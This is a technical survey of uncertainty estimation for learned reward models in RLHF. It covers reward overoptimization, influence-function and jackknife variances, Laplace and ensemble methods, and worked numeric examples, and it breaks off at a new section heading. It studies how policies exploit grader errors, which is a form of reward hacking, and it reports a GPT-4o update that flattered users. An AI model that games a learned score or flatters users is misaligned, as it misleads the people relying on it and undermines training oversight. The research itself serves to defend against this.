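# Uncertainty estimates for learned reward and grader models in alignment training

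## Learned scores and why their errors matter in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard way to train a language model toward qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a second neural network, called the reward model, to those comparisons. Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to earn high scores from the reward model. Some developers instead prompt a language model to do the judging. The word "grader" covers both reward models and prompted judges.

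A grader learns from a limited set of judgments, so some of its scores are wrong. These errors don't average out in training, as they roughly do in many other uses of a statistical model, because the policy shifts toward responses that score well, including those the grader overrates. Research on uncertainty estimates for reward models aims to measure how well the grader's training data support each score, so that policy training can discount poorly supported scores.

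### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 preference pairs, each made of two responses and a label for the better one. The researchers then removed a language model's final layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the model to output a single number instead. $r(x,y)$ denotes the number it gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$.

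The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, turns two such scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimize the average, over all preference pairs, of

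$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. A pair that the network ranks correctly by 3 points adds about 0.05 to the loss. A pair that it ranks wrongly by 3 points adds about 3.05.

Only differences enter this loss. Add any constant $c(x)$ to every score on a prompt, and it cancels:

$$[r(x,y_1)+c(x)] - [r(x,y_2)+c(x)] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

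*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that the constant may even vary from prompt to prompt. A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing alone, and the comparisons give no basis for judging it against a score on another prompt. Developers fix the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The free constant also complicates uncertainty estimates, because two reward models can agree on every comparison and still give very different scores. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, warns that treating the spread of raw scores as uncertainty overstates it in such cases. For this reason, its training loss includes a term that pulls scores toward zero.

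A single score per response also cannot represent some human preferences, such as those of raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry form, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses the developers sampled for comparison. Collecting more comparisons in the same way would not remove this dependence.

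### Two ways to optimize against a score

In reinforcement learning, the policy $\pi$ usually maximizes the score minus a charge for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's probability, taken over the policy's own responses. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the KL penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gave two reasons for this penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model saw in training.

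The objective has an exact solution, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy depends exponentially on the score, so if the reward model overrates one response by $\delta$, the policy makes that response $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times too likely relative to a correctly scored one. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of half a point multiplies the odds by about 148. The KL penalty softens this effect by the same rule for every response, whether its score rests on thousands of similar comparisons or on none.

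Best-of-n needs no training. The policy draws $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. To compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, researchers estimate its KL divergence with the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula is an upper bound on the true KL divergence. The formula gives about 6 nats (the unit of KL under natural logarithms) for 1,000 responses and about 10 for 60,000.

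### Overoptimization

Mild optimization against a reward model usually helps. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies with progressively lighter KL penalties and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Quality rose at first, then fell below what the reward model predicted, and under the lightest penalties the scores were anti-correlated with human preference. Overoptimization means continuing to train after true quality starts to fall, while the learned score still rises.

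Tracing that curve in detail takes more human labels than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human labelers. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the outputs with both the proxy and the gold model.

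The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient above. For best-of-n the peak lies at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ lets optimization go further before it does harm. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data only up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, so the evidence for it includes data they had not seen when they chose it.

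Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. A KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given distance from the start, but not its gold score. The penalty acted like early stopping, though the researchers cautioned that this result may depend on their training settings.

The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one of the experiment's prompts, illustrates the mechanism. Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 responses, it was one about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Individual prompts are noisy, and among 30,000 responses the top one (a pothole) happened to have a good gold score again. The smooth rise and fall in gold score appears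 only in averages over many prompts.

Why does the gold score fall, when it might merely level off? Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the expected gain in true reward is the proxy's gain times

$$\frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

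That fraction is positive, so under this kind of noise more optimization would always bring some improvement. Gao and colleagues attributed the downturn mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They did not test this interpretation separately, but the case for uncertainty estimates relies on it. A measure of how well the data cover a response could flag errors on unfamiliar responses, but it would help much less with errors scattered evenly among familiar ones.

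The models in that experiment belong to the GPT-3 generation, so its specific numbers are dated, but later studies have reused its design. Coste, Anwar, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used it to test ensembles, which are groups of reward models whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, scaled it up to a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion and as many as 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain in gold score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their data clearly rule out linear growth, but for the smallest proxies they barely distinguish this law from a plain logarithm. Under either law, the gain grows slowly as comparisons are added. If it were exactly proportional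 to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about a quarter.

Training has also amplified small scoring errors in deployed systems. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the signal tended to score responses that mentioned the creatures higher than responses to the same problem that did not. Training amplified the habit, and it spread to conversations where nobody had chosen the personality.

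### Missing data and real disagreement

A reward model's judgment of a comparison can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, and more data could reduce it. For example, if raters have only compared summaries of about 40 words and the policy produces one of 400, the data don't establish whether raters would like it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real disagreement or noise in the labels. If raters split evenly between a frank reply to a grieving user and a gentle one, collecting more labels would not remove the disagreement.

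The predicted probability can be 50% in both cases, so it cannot separate them. *RewardUQ* gives a standard decomposition that can. Let $p_\theta$ be the probability that one response beats the other under parameters $\theta$, and consider all the parameter settings that fit the training data about equally well. The variance of the label then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p_\theta]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

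For the 400-word summary, half of those settings might give 95% and the other half 5%. The average is then 50%, with an epistemic part of about 0.20 and an aleatoric part of about 0.05. For the two replies to the grieving user, every setting gives 50%, so the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25, which is the same total as for the summary.

Only epistemic uncertainty means that a score is unreliable because there is too little data. When raters split evenly, a score difference of zero is correct, and a training method that lowered the reward there would penalize the policy over a matter of taste. Such cases are common. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The usual data format also hides these cases, since a pair can get the same single label whether 51% or 99% of people would prefer the chosen response. Hahami and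 colleagues argue that this makes the fitted probabilities less accurate.

A score can have low epistemic uncertainty and still be wrong, however. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes label errors, which come from the limits of human judgment, from errors that a reward model makes when it generalizes. More data with the same label errors makes a reward model more certain of the wrong scores. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one likely cause was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Estimating uncertainty from missing data does little to detect such a problem, because the ratings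 themselves are biased. Gao and colleagues' design excludes these failures because it defines the gold model's judgment as correct.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the comparisons to which it gives 70% turn out as predicted. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting predictions into bins by stated probability and averaging the gap between the average prediction and the actual frequency in each bin, weighted by bin size.

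A reward model can be well calibrated even if its probabilities don't show which of its rankings are wrong. A model that ranks 700 of 1,000 preference pairs correctly and gives 70% to its choice on every pair has zero calibration error, but its probabilities don't help find the 300 mistakes. Another model might also rank 700 correctly, but give 90% on 500 pairs, of which it gets 450 right, and 50% on the other 500, of which it gets 250 right. Its calibration error is also zero, but 250 of its 300 mistakes are among the pairs where it gave 50%. *RewardUQ* reports a milder case in real reward models. Those built on language models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters had similarly low calibration error, but the predictions of the smaller ones clustered around 50%. For this reason, *RewardUQ* also counts the pairs that a model ranks wrongly even though the uncertainty ranges around the two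 scores do not overlap.

A reward model's calibration also depends on which responses it is scoring. Optimization changes the set of responses and selects those with high scores, so a model that is calibrated on ordinary responses can still be badly overconfident about the highest-scoring response out of 10,000.

Uncertainty estimates therefore need to be tested in two ways. The first test is whether the estimate is high on responses that the reward model overrates. The second is whether using the estimate, for instance by subtracting a penalty from the reward where uncertainty is high, produces a better policy than a stronger KL penalty or earlier stopping would. An estimate that finds errors in held-out comparisons may still not produce a better policy, because training moves the policy toward responses on which nobody has checked the reward model or the estimate.

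## How influence functions yield an uncertainty estimate

An influence function, a tool from statistics, is a first-order estimate of how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. A reward model's training examples are preference pairs. If slightly reweighting those pairs would change a response's score a lot, a different sample of pairs would probably have given a different score, so the score is less reliable. The calculation needs only one trained model, whereas an ensemble needs several.

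A closely related formula from Bayesian statistics measures how well the training pairs cover the features of a response. The influence-based and Bayesian estimates are nearly equal where comparisons are plentiful. They differ most for features that never varied in training, and a policy trained to find high scores can easily produce responses with such features.

### The influence of one preference pair

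The derivation is simplest for a reward model with a linear head. A language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the feature vector $z$, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers, $r = \theta^\top z$. Training changes only the weights $\theta$. For preference pair $i$, let $d_i$ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, and let $p_i = \sigma(\theta^\top d_i)$ be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The pair's loss and gradient are

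$$\ell_i = -\log p_i, \qquad \nabla \ell_i = -(1-p_i)\,d_i$$

Training minimizes the total

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

where the last term pulls the weights toward zero and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. At the fitted weights $\hat\theta$, the gradient of $L$ is zero.

Now give pair $i$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. The new optimum $\theta_\varepsilon$ satisfies

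$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla \ell_i(\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Close to $\hat\theta$, the gradient $\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon)$ is approximately $H(\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta)$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. Substituting this and solving for the change in the weights gives the influence of the pair on the parameters:

$$\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i = (1-p_i)\,H^{-1}d_i$$

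The chain rule then gives its influence on the score of any response with features $z$:

$$I_i(z) = (1-p_i)\; z^\top H^{-1} d_i$$

The factor $1-p_i$ is large when the model gives the recorded label a low probability. A pair whose label gets 5% has a factor 19 times as large as a pair whose label gets 95%. The matrix $H^{-1}$ accounts for all the other pairs. For a linear head,

$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I$$

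so every pair that differs along some direction adds to $H$ in that direction. Where many pairs have already fixed the weights, $H$ is large, its inverse is small, and one more pair changes little.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this classical formula into deep learning. They used it to trace predictions back to training examples and to find mislabeled ones, not to measure uncertainty. To test the formula, they trained a logistic regression model to classify handwritten digits, then deleted training images one at a time and retrained the model after each deletion. For the 500 most influential images, the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual changes.

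The formula extends to a full neural network if we replace $z$ with the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters. Directly inverting the Hessian of a network with $P$ parameters takes on the order of $P^3$ operations, which is infeasible for large models. Koh and Liang therefore approximated $H^{-1}z$ by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. The derivation also assumes that the loss has one minimum and curves upward in every direction, which is true for a linear head with $\lambda > 0$ but not for a deep network. For deep networks, the approximate Hessian and the non-convex loss therefore both add error.

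### From influences to a variance

To learn how much a score depends on the particular comparisons in the dataset, a researcher could in principle collect new comparisons many times and refit the model each time. The bootstrap imitates this by drawing $n$ comparisons at random, with replacement, from the $n$ already in the dataset. The researcher refits the model on this sample, records the score and repeats the process. The variance of the recorded scores is the uncertainty estimate.

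The infinitesimal jackknife replaces each refit with a first-order prediction. If pair $i$ appears $c_i$ times, the score changes by about $\sum_i (c_i - 1)\,I_i(z)$. For large $n$, each count has a variance close to 1 and the counts are almost uncorrelated, so the variance of the sum is

$$V_{\text{IJ}}(z) = \sum_i I_i(z)^2 = \sum_i (1-p_i)^2\,\big(z^\top H^{-1} d_i\big)^2$$

The estimate has to square the influences before summing them. With $\lambda = 0$, the gradients of all pairs sum to zero at the optimum, so the unsquared influences on any score also sum to zero.

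The name "infinitesimal jackknife" goes back at least to a 1972 Bell Laboratories memorandum by L. Jaeckel, cited in *Asymptotic equivalence of the jackknife and infinitesimal jackknife variance estimators*. *The Infinitesimal Jackknife and Combinations of Models* (2022) defines influence by shifting a share of the whole dataset onto one example, so its formula has an extra factor of $1/n^2$ but gives the same result. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2018) recommends the method for modern machine learning because, with large datasets, refitting takes more computation and the approximation is more accurate.

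### The Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian reads the term $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ as a prior belief that each weight is normally distributed around zero with variance $1/\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is the prior strength. The Laplace approximation then describes the remaining uncertainty about the weights, given the comparisons, by a normal distribution with center $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. Because the score is linear in the weights, its variance is

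$$V_{\text{Bayes}}(z) = z^\top H^{-1} z$$

*RewardUQ* includes a reward model of this type and uses the square root of this quantity as its uncertainty.

$z^\top H^{-1}z$ is small if many training pairs differed along the direction $z$, and large if few did. It also grows with the size of $z$, since doubling every feature of a response doubles the standard deviation. The labels affect it only through the fitted weights.

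The jackknife variance additionally depends on how well the model fits the labels, through the factors $(1-p_i)^2$. If the model's probabilities are correct, the average value of this factor over possible labels is $p_i(1-p_i)$, the same weight that appears in the Hessian. Substituting it gives

$$V_{\text{IJ}}(z) \approx z^\top H^{-1} z - \lambda\, z^\top H^{-2} z$$

The formulas therefore match when the model's probabilities are right and the data outweigh the prior in the direction of $z$. Where the prior dominates, the subtracted term is large, so the jackknife estimate is much smaller.

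### An example with two responses

Suppose a linear reward has two features, fitted weights $(1, 0.8)$ and prior strength 1. Forty training pairs differ by one unit in feature 1 only, and four differ by one unit in feature 2 only.

When two responses differ only in feature 1, the model predicts that the one with more of the feature is preferred with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, so each such pair adds $0.731 \times 0.269 = 0.197$ to the Hessian's first diagonal entry. With forty pairs and the prior, that entry is $40 \times 0.197 + 1 = 8.86$. For feature 2, the probability is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.690$ and each pair adds 0.214, so four pairs and the prior give a second entry of $4 \times 0.214 + 1 = 1.86$. The off-diagonal entries are zero because no pair differs in both features, so $H \approx \mathrm{diag}(8.86, 1.86)$.

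We now score two new responses. Response A has features $(2, 0)$, a score of 2.0 and a Bayesian variance of $2^2/8.86$. Response B has features $(0, 3)$, a score of 2.4 and a variance of $3^2/1.86$. The jackknife values below use $p_i(1-p_i)$ in place of the squared residuals $(1-p_i)^2$.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Bayesian standard deviation | 0.67 | 2.20 |
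| Score minus one Bayesian standard deviation | 1.33 | 0.20 |
| Jackknife standard deviation | 0.63 | 1.50 |
| Score minus one jackknife standard deviation | 1.37 | 0.90 |

B has the higher plain score, but its lead comes from tripling an effect estimated from only four pairs, each with a gap of one unit. Subtracting one standard deviation reverses the choice under either estimate. The choice reverses above about 0.26 standard deviations with the Bayesian estimate and about 0.46 with the jackknife.

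With so few pairs, the real labels can change the jackknife estimate considerably. If one of the four labels favored the response with less of feature 2, B's standard deviation would be 1.41. If all four favored the response with more of it, the standard deviation would fall to 1.00, with the fitted weights held fixed. The Bayesian estimate would stay at 2.20 in both cases. Four labels that agree fit the model better, but a cautious developer may not want agreement in such a small sample to halve the estimated uncertainty.

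### A feature that no training pair varied

If the model had a third feature with the same value in both responses of every training pair, the comparisons would contribute nothing to that feature's entry in the Hessian, which would equal the prior strength, 1. For a response with features $(0, 0, 3)$, the Bayesian standard deviation would be $\sqrt{3^2/1} = 3$, while the jackknife standard deviation would be zero.

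The estimate is zero because influence measures how the score changes when the training pairs are reweighted. Every $d_i$ has a zero in the third position, so doubling or deleting a pair does not change the third weight, and $z^\top H^{-1}d_i = 0$ for every pair. The estimate accurately describes how the score responds to resampling, but it is a poor guide to whether the score is right, because it does not distinguish a weight that the data determined precisely from one that the data did not affect at all.

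The Bayesian figure of 3 comes entirely from the prior, which is an assumption about how large an untested effect might be, so it isn't a measurement either. With a prior strength of 4, the figure would be 1.5. With $\lambda = 0$, the Hessian would have no inverse, and researchers then usually add a small constant, called damping, to its diagonal. Damping has the same effect on the formula as the prior strength, so a damping value chosen for numerical convenience also sets the uncertainty in untested directions.

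In this example, the pull toward zero would leave the third weight at zero, so feature 3 could not raise a score. But many networks start from random weights, and without that pull an untouched weight keeps its starting value. If that value is 0.5, a response with features $(2, 0, 3)$ scores 3.5, well above A and B, while its jackknife standard deviation is 0.63, the same as A's. A policy could raise its score indefinitely by adding more of feature 3 without increasing the jackknife standard deviation. A Bayesian estimate with its prior centered on the starting weights would give this response a standard deviation of 3.07.

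The problem is milder in directions with a little data. The following table shows the standard deviation of B's score for different numbers of pairs that differ in feature 2, with the weight again held at 0.8.

| Pairs that differ in feature 2 | Bayesian | Jackknife |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 2.20 | 1.50 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 400 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The Bayesian estimate of uncertainty falls with every added comparison pair. The jackknife estimate rises at first, peaks at about five pairs and then falls, so a score based on one pair looks more certain than a score based on four. With 40 pairs or more, the choice of formula hardly matters.

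### Auditing the predictions of a trained model

Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, used influence functions to build a general check on individual predictions. Their procedure, resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), repeatedly draws bootstrap counts for a trained model's training examples. For each draw, it uses the influence formula to approximate the parameters that refitting would give, then records the resulting model's prediction. The variance of these predictions is the uncertainty score. They prove that this variance approaches the sum of squared influences as the number of training examples grows.

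They interpret each term of that sum as a squared training error multiplied by the similarity between the new input and a training example, with similarity defined by the model's gradients. The score is therefore low when the model made small errors on similar examples, which they call the local fit criterion. It also reflects density, meaning how much training data lies nearby, while the Laplace approximation reflects only density.

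Schulam and Saria tested RUE on eight small regression datasets, using a network with 50 hidden units. On most of them, RUE was better than the Laplace approximation at flagging predictions with large errors. On one, a power plant dataset, every method did about as well as guessing. Deep ensembles, which are sets of networks trained on the same data with different random seeds, assigned more probability to the true outcomes than RUE did on all eight datasets. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) later presented RUE as a tool that physicists can apply to a model they have already trained.

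A later comparison reversed the ranking of RUE and the Laplace approximation. In *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, Lu, Ie and Sha (2020) trained a classifier on handwritten digits and tested whether its uncertainty could separate digits from unfamiliar images. Their measure was the area under the ROC curve, the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a digit. Using only the network's last layer, the Laplace covariance $H^{-1}$ reached 96.9%. The covariance behind the jackknife, which places the squared gradients between two copies of $H^{-1}$, reached 93.4%, and RUE reached only 64.7%. Lu and colleagues suggest that resampling the training examples does not capture the full variation of the parameters.

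The choice of test inputs probably explains much of this disagreement. Schulam and Saria drew test points from the same datasets as their training points, so few of them would lie in directions that the training data didn't cover, and information about training errors was useful. Lu and colleagues used images from another source, where coverage matters more. The experiments also used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the test inputs. A policy under training moves away from the responses that raters compared, so its outputs are more like Lu and colleagues' unfamiliar images.

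### Local ensembles

*Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) presents a score for parameter directions that the training data do little to constrain. The score is based on the eigenvectors of the training loss's Hessian. Moving the parameters along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue quickly raises the loss, whereas moving them along one with an eigenvalue near zero barely changes it. Models along such a flat direction fit the training data about equally well but may make different predictions for a new input.

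The method finds the $m$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and removes them. If the columns of $U_m$ are the remaining, flat eigenvectors and $g$ is the gradient of the prediction, the score is

$$\mathcal{E}_m = \big\|U_m^\top g\big\|$$

Madras and colleagues prove that, to first order, this quantity is proportional to the standard deviation of predictions when the parameters vary randomly along the flat directions. They argue that influence-based and Laplace estimates work well when the data constrain the parameters, and poorly when the Hessian has eigenvalues near zero. The usual remedy is damping, which treats those eigenvalues as a numerical problem, but Madras and colleagues consider them a clear sign that the model is extrapolating.

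In the example with three features, the eigenvalues from the comparisons alone are 7.86, 0.86 and 0. With $m = 2$, only feature 3 counts as flat, so the response $(0,0,3)$ gets a score of 3 and response B, with its four supporting pairs, gets zero. With $m = 1$, both get a score of 3. The method thus detects the case that the jackknife misses, but it replaces a gradual measure of coverage with a cutoff. *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits* (2025), which applies the score to models that run on quantum computers, also reports that the score's success depends heavily on $m$.

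To test the method, Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks with different seeds on each of four small datasets and compared the score with the spread of the networks' predictions. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.87. In another test, they trained networks on a wavy curve with a gap in the middle of the data. The networks disagreed widely beyond the two ends of the data and much less inside the gap, although they had no data there either. Agreement among separately trained networks therefore doesn't prove that the data support a prediction.

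### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

*Discriminative Jackknife* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) uses influence functions to construct intervals with a coverage guarantee, which a standard deviation alone does not provide. For each training example, the method estimates the parameters the model would have had without that example. It then computes the reduced model's error on the omitted example and the change that the omission causes in the prediction for a new input. The errors set a general width for the intervals, while the changes in prediction can widen the interval for inputs where the model depends heavily on a few examples. The method combines the two quantities across all training examples and takes quantiles to obtain the ends of the interval.

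For intervals meant to contain the true value with probability $1-\alpha$, the method guarantees a probability of at least $1-2\alpha$, so a 90% target carries a guarantee of 80%. The proof uses an infinite series of influence terms, starting with the ordinary influence function, but in practice Alaa and van der Schaar used only the first two. In a simulation where the data clustered around zero, the first term alone gave intervals of the same width everywhere, and adding the second widened them where data were scarce.

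On four small regression datasets, the discriminative jackknife's intervals contained between 93.8% and 99.8% of the true values, against a target of 90%. Intervals from deep ensembles contained at most 24%. The jackknife was weaker at telling reliable predictions from unreliable ones, which matters more for cautious training. Three Bayesian methods did this better on the housing dataset, and on the energy dataset the jackknife scored lowest of the four methods that beat guessing.

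This approach has further problems with reward models. The guarantee applies to an observable outcome, such as a house price, but raters report only which of two responses they prefer, not a true score. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and policy training changes the distribution of inputs. Finally, if the two responses in every training pair match on some feature, omitting any single pair doesn't change that feature's effect on the score. To first order, the interval for a response with that feature is therefore no wider than for a familiar response.

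### Variation from data and variation from training

Influence functions start from one trained model and estimate how it would change if it were trained on different data. Deep ensembles keep the data fixed and vary the random seed, which controls the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, call the first source of variation data variability and the second procedural variability. Averaging the predictions of $m$ networks divides the procedural part of the variance by $m$ and leaves the data part unchanged.

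With $\lambda > 0$, the linear head's loss has a single minimum, so fully trained heads with different seeds all reach the same weights. An ensemble of such heads would show no disagreement about response B, even though the Bayesian standard deviation for B is 2.20. *RewardUQ* keeps its ensemble members diverse by pulling each one toward its own random starting weights instead of toward zero.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured both sources in deep networks. Theirs is a frequentist account, meaning that it defines uncertainty by how results vary over repeated samples of data. They begin from a Bayesian quantity, the mutual information between the parameters and the label of a new input, which is the amount of uncertainty about the label that knowing the true parameters would remove. For a two-way choice with true probability $p$ and a large dataset,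 they show that it is approximately

$$\frac{\text{variance of the predicted probability}}{2p(1-p)}$$

The same variance raises the uncertainty estimate more when $p$ is close to 0 or 1, because the outcome is then nearly certain and more data could establish that.

Jain and Bates prove that the bootstrap estimates this quantity correctly as the dataset grows, provided that the model can represent the truth and the data determine its parameters. They acknowledge that these assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. They then split the bootstrap estimate into a part due to resampled data and a part due to seeds. For most tasks, they trained 25 networks on each of 25 resampled datasets.

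Seeds contributed more uncertainty than resampling in all four tasks. Resampling contributed 11% as much as seeds for CIFAR-10, 30% for ImageNet, 37% for news articles and 66% for images of skin lesions. Ordinary deep ensembles ranked test inputs in nearly the same order as seed uncertainty did, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. These results support using ensembles for deep networks and suggest that a pure influence estimate leaves out the larger share of the uncertainty.

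In a further experiment, Jain and Bates trained one small network on handwritten digits and used influence functions to approximate refitting its last two layers 100 times. The uncertainty estimates correlated with those from Monte Carlo dropout, which are based on how much predictions vary when random parts of the network are switched off, but were about ten times smaller. Jain and Bates suspect this is because a single trained model misses the variation between training runs. Dropout is also an approximation, so the experiment does not establish how large the estimates should be.

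How far these results apply to a reward model depends on which parts of the model developers train. The skin lesion task most resembles training a reward head on fixed features, because a small network learned from features that a larger, pretrained network had extracted from 900 images. Resampling also mattered most in that task. The news classifier, a small language model with a new output layer, is closer to a reward model whose developers train every layer.

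Adding a data estimate to a seed estimate is not straightforward either. In *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021), an earlier draft of the 2023 work, Huang, Lam and Zhang proposed using influence functions to estimate the data part and assumed the two parts were uncorrelated. In a note added in 2023, they called that assumption too restrictive in practice.

### Application to reward models

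Koh and Liang, Schulam and Saria, Madras and colleagues, Alaa and van der Schaar, and Jain and Bates ran their experiments on images, news text and small tables of numbers. None of them used reward models. Their mathematics applies to preference pairs, but their results are only indirect evidence of how well the estimates would work on scores for long written responses.

*RewardUQ* tests the Bayesian linear head directly, but its experiments leave the factors $p_i(1-p_i)$ out of the Hessian. Those factors change whenever the weights change, and recomputing them takes a lot of computation for developers who keep adding comparisons. In the example with two responses, the simplified Hessian is $\mathrm{diag}(41, 5)$, and the standard deviations fall to 0.31 for A and 1.34 for B. Subtracting one standard deviation still favors A, by 1.69 to 1.06. The simplification loses some information, though,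 because it gives the same weight to a pair the model predicts with 99% probability as to one it predicts with 50%. The full formula gives the 50% pair about 25 times the weight of the 99% pair.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) takes a classical approach, deriving confidence intervals for a learned reward when raters differ. It estimates the reward's parameters jointly with a second set that describes how the raters differ. Estimating the second set uses some of the information in the comparisons, so the variance of the learned reward is larger than one would calculate by assuming identical raters.

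Comparisons don't determine the constant that can be added to every reward on a prompt, and this can also inflate the Bayesian estimate. A feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out of every $d_i$, so the formula treats its weight as unknown, even though the feature has no bearing on which response is better. If responses A and B both had a value of 3 on such a feature, with a fitted weight of zero, their standard deviations would rise to 3.07 and 3.72. A's lead after subtracting one standard deviation from each reward would shrink from 1.13 to 0.25. Applying the formula to the difference between the two feature vectors avoids this because the shared feature cancels. B's 0.4-point lead before the subtraction then has a standard deviation of 2.30, whatever the feature's value.

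## Other ways to estimate uncertainty in a score

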